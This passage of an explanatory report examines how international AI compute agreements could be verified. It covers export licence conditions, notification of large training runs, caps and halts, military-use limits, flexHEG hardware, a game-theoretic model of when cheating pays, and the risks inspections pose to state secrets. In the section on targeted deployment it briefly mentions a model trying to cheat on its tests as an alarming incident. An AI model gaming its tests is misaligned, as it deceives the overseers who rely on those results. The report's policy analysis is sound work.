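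## Which agreements each kind of evidence can support

The 50,000 missing chips would undermine some agreements and hardly affect others, depending on what the parties promised. Four possible rules illustrate the difference.

| Rule | Are checks on governed chips enough? | What the verifier must know about other chips | Error it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition on identified exported chips | Yes, if the chips can measure what the condition limits | Nothing | A few missing chips |
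| Notification of large training runs | Only for runs on those chips | That they are too few for a notifiable run, or what they ran | Less compute than a notifiable run takes |
| Worldwide cap or halt | No | The same, in every country | From about 80,000 H100s down to 80, depending on the cap |
| Limit on military use | No | Their purpose, even in small numbers | Almost none for the most dangerous uses |

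### A licence condition on exported chips

Suppose a government lets a company export 20,000 H100s to a data centre in Malaysia, on condition that they stay there and are never used to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The condition applies only to those chips, so attestations and inspections can show whether the buyer has complied. The buyer has still complied if somebody else trains a larger model on other hardware.

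The government can also put the burden of proof on the buyer by treating any chip that stops responding to location checks as missing until the buyer produces it. If 200 chips disappear, the buyer has broken the condition, but those chips would need about four years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The government can tolerate that loss and refuse further exports.

Aarne and Petrie expect export conditions to be among the first uses of hardware-based verification. They noted in 2025 that the United States mainly worried about certain uses by entities in China and a handful of other countries, but had extended its restrictions to more countries because chips might leak from there. Honest buyers in the added countries would benefit from being able to prove compliance. The mechanism would also have to satisfy only the exporting government, rather than a group of rivals.

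However, a buyer's compliance doesn't show that the export policy is working. A rival state may still use smuggled or domestically made chips to train the model the exporter is worried about.

### Notification of large training runs

A notification rule requires developers to report a large training run before it starts. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, examines a hypothetical agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would get advance warning of the other's largest runs.

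Governed chips could block any run that the developer hasn't reported. The verifier has to reconstruct how ungoverned chips were used or show that there are too few of them for a notifiable run. The verifier might accept the 50,000 missing H100s if the threshold were 10²⁷ FLOP, but not if it were 10²⁶ FLOP, because those chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty discussed earlier, sets its reporting threshold at 10²² FLOP. It estimates that 16 H100s could reach that in about a week, using 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, so no national chip count could rule out an unreported run of that size.

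A verifier can accept more doubt about compliance with a notification rule than with a ban, because if it misses one run just above the threshold, it loses only some warning. Late detection is a bigger problem, because evidence that arrives a month after a run has ended can support a penalty but comes too late to give the warning the rule was meant to provide.

Penalties may be enough to keep companies honest. Cankaya borrows a condition from cryptography, under which cheating doesn't pay if

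chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a company would gain $100 million from an unreported run and lose $1 billion if caught, a detection chance above 10 per cent should deter it. A state that expects a lasting military advantage may value the gain far above any penalty others could impose.

### A worldwide cap or halt

A worldwide cap has to hold in countries that never signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

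The tolerable error depends on the compute cap. For secret runs of at most a year, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP allows an error of about 8 per cent of the example state's chips, which a good chip balance can achieve. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows only 0.008 per cent, so the verifier has to rely on searches, and even a thorough search can only show that a hidden site is unlikely.

The acceptable chance of a successful violation depends on what one violation could do. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction, so they consider even one successful violation unacceptable. Someone who expects a secret run to give its owner only a temporary lead can accept more risk.

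### A limit on military use

States might want to prove to each other that their armed drones always keep a human involved in decisions. Aarne and Petrie discuss fitting drones with flexHEG devices for this purpose, but call the idea speculative. A chip can hardly determine whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs. In a war, the owner might replace the governed chip with an unrestricted one or convert civilian drones to military use.

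A small cluster can run a trained model, and a drone carries its own chips, so even a tiny amount of ungoverned compute matters. The parties may tolerate a small miscount if the agreement limits the number of autonomous drones, but a single violation could be catastrophic if it forbids AI from launching nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons to face severe political obstacles as well as technical ones.

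Rules about military data centres are easier to verify. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such a site could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only minimal signed statements, for example that it trained nothing above an agreed size. Those statements wouldn't show how the armed forces used the models trained there.

### Enforcing a rule at a few sites or everywhere

Governments could require flexHEG devices only in selected places, such as the data centres that train the most powerful models. Aarne and Petrie call this targeted deployment. Comprehensive deployment would put the devices on all new AI chips for data centres.

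With targeted deployment, a developer could prove how it trained a model, which might reassure rivals who would otherwise feel pressure to cut corners. If governed chips were scarce, the developer could use them only for safety tests on the finished model. It could also prove that an alarming incident, such as a model trying to cheat on its tests, had really happened. Without proof, rivals might suspect that the report was a trick to make them slow down.

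Targeted enforcement adds much less. Suppose a company has 100,000 governed H100s that block any unlicensed run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and can rent 50,000 ungoverned H100s elsewhere. Without the block, a run of that size would take 29 days on the company's own chips. With the block, the company can move the run to the rented chips and finish in 58 days, so enforcement delays it by 29 days and adds the rent. Aarne and Petrie also consider the benefit limited, though targeted enforcement could help a developer that wants to bind itself for a fixed period.

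Comprehensive deployment makes it harder to move the work to ungoverned chips, because fewer of them are available over time. A state could still divert governed chips to a secret site and claim to have lost them, but this would help it break the rule only if the chips verified compliance without enforcing it, or if the state could defeat the tamper-proofing.

Older chips remain a problem even when every new chip is governed. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. The 150,000 older chips in the example could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days, however many governed chips the state adds.

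### Verification-based and ruleset-based agreements

Comprehensive deployment could support two kinds of agreement. In one, a verification-based agreement, states use the devices to prove that they are following the rules, but the chips can still run anything. If one state breaks the rules or stops providing proof, the others can retaliate and will probably stop complying too.

In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, and no party can change the rules without the other parties' signatures. A state that wanted to leave would first have to produce new chips without the mechanism, which would give the others time to react.

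This protection could backfire if one state secretly found a flaw that let it disable the mechanism on many chips at once. That state could then race ahead while its rivals' chips still enforced the rules, and refuse to sign any update that would lift those rules. Under a verification-based agreement, the rivals could respond as soon as they noticed. But everyone would then have large numbers of unrestricted chips, and a dangerous race could begin very quickly.

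The parties must also decide what happens if they can't agree on an update. Devices that need regular renewal would stop working without it. If new rules needed every major state's signature and nothing else could extend the old ones, any of those states could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a majority could be allowed to extend the existing rules. With three signatories, though, two could still threaten to withhold an extension unless the third made concessions.

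Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the risks that worried the parties. They would prefer a ruleset if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for only a few hours, but they did not consider that plausible in 2025.

### When cheating would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether states would keep such an agreement. Two equally placed powers can cooperate or cheat, and once one is caught cheating, both race to develop AI without restrictions. The model has four quantities:

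- **U(C)** is the value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race.
- **P(doom)** is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or loss of control over AI.
- **P(W | D)** is the chance that the first side to cheat wins, if no catastrophe happens.

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

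U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

For U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much the parties want to win:

| Value of winning | Limit if P(doom) = 5% | Limit if P(doom) = 10% | Limit if P(doom) = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
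| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

In the bottom row, cheating pays even if it gives no head start, because an even chance of winning is already above the limit.

Aarne and Petrie base their 10 per cent figure on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and an uncoordinated race is presumably more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie's value of 1.5 for winning is harder to defend. It is a compromise between states that care little about gaining more than they have and states that value every extra resource equally, for which the paper's estimate is between 2 and 10.

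Hidden compute affects the cheater's chance of winning. Suppose a cheater has a 50 per cent chance of winning if its rival discovers the secret project early, and a 90 per cent chance otherwise. With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the agreement is stable if the chance of early discovery is above 40 per cent. With U(W) = 2, the chance of early discovery has to be above 86 per cent. A search good enough for one pair of rivals may therefore be inadequate for another.

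One formula in the paper's appendix is wrong. It gives 1 / U(W) as the level of P(doom) above which cooperation is stable whatever the cheater's chance of winning, but the paper's inequality gives 1 − 1 / U(W). If winning is worth 3, the threshold is a 67 per cent risk of catastrophe, not 33 per cent. The mistake doesn't affect the 74 per cent figure.

The model also treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, which, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, may make agreements look more stable than they are. A state would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 per cent limit falls to 68 per cent. The model also assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement. In practice, violations range from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in secret, and a state that is caught might win back some trust by accepting more intrusive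 inspections.

A state that is ahead has less reason to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and values victory 1.5 times as much as cooperation, it gains from joining only if the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 per cent. The other side could offer concessions to make cooperation worth more to it.

### Moving chips into monitored sites or switching them off

Scher and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms secure enough for this purpose to take another two to five years, and would reduce the number of unmonitored chips in the meantime. Their proposed treaty would require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect.

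Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Each state would update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Inspectors would then monitor the chips like any other known ungoverned compute. The treaty requires chips they can't verify to be shut down, which would simplify their work but could be expensive. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s, switching off 150,000 of them would idle about $4.7 billion of hardware.

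Consolidation alone doesn't solve the problem of the 50,000 missing chips. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to find small clusters through sales records, reporting laws and police investigations, with international inspectors overseeing the work. This could work well against companies that hide chips from their government, but Scher and colleagues admit it may not be enough if the government itself undermines the search.

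Military and intelligence data centres are another weak point. The treaty would give foreign inspectors less physical access there and rely more on automated checks. This makes the treaty easier for states to accept, but some of the lightest inspections might then take place where governments have the strongest reasons to cheat. Scher and colleagues mention that other parties may also consider the arrangement unfair.

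The treaty would also restrict AI research. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, five H100s will do next year what takes 16 today, and inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limit on cluster size meaningful.

Scher and colleagues also concede that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose sensitive information. Critics could object that central control of chips and surveillance of researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be worse, because it might leave the most powerful technology in the hands of one to ten people. That answer will persuade only readers who think superintelligence could arrive fairly soon.

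The opposite objection is that the plan leaves too many chips. A state that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden run at once, whereas rebuilding the necessary infrastructure might take a decade or more if the world had destroyed its AI chips and dismantled the supply chain. Scher and colleagues keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI models. They rely on other states to intervene, which would be easier if the chips were in a few known places.

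### Why better evidence can expose secrets

Inspectors who check whether a data centre follows the rules may also learn other things. The War on the Rocks article draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures one state can reveal weaknesses in the other that the first could exploit in a war.

The problem is worse when permitted and forbidden work look alike or happen in the same place. A missile silo is large and immobile, and has few other uses. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may be in a factory full of trade secrets. AI data centres fall between these cases. Large ones are easy to see, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power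 and where the bottlenecks are.

Better analysis doesn't necessarily ease this conflict. Software that spots a forbidden run in power and network data may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The inspected state also has to consider what future software could extract from data it hands over today.

Cankaya's system reduces this risk because the verifier takes away only hashes, while the underlying records stay with the prover. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand an attack by a state.

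### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would need an on-site inspection. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Every visit was also an opportunity to spy, so each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The War on the Rocks article points out that neither number came from a technical expert.

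Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspecting three at random would give a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give a 7 per cent chance. An expert can calculate those figures, but they don't show whether the extra 4 percentage points are worth four more visits by foreigners who may be spies.

The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by banning only training runs too large to hide.

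Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to decide how much doubt to accept. If a search leaves a 1 per cent chance of a hidden data centre, one government may call that safe and another may demand more inspections. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use any remaining doubt to ask for even more access, which would expose more secrets. According to the article, verification also can't create a shared interest in restraint. A state that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival any warning.

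### What has to come first

Harack and colleagues think that rules on data-centre AI could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Their scheme needs special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that can check confidential work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks some simpler facts can be verified now or will be soon, including the amount of compute, its rough location, and how operators divide it between training and inference.

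None of this would reveal an undeclared data centre. For Koopmanschap and Barten, how long an agreement remains enforceable therefore depends on the search for hidden compute, while Cankaya leaves that search aside as a mainly political problem.

The obstacles to verification are probably partly political and partly technical. Politics determines whether inspectors can enter a suspicious building and whether employees can safely report a secret project. But even a cooperative government may struggle to find every cluster of 100 chips, so an agreement that depends on finding them all also has a technical problem.

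Political support is a separate obstacle. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding stricter rules as support grows. The early measures could rely on evidence from declared data centres, but a halt would also require finding undeclared ones.
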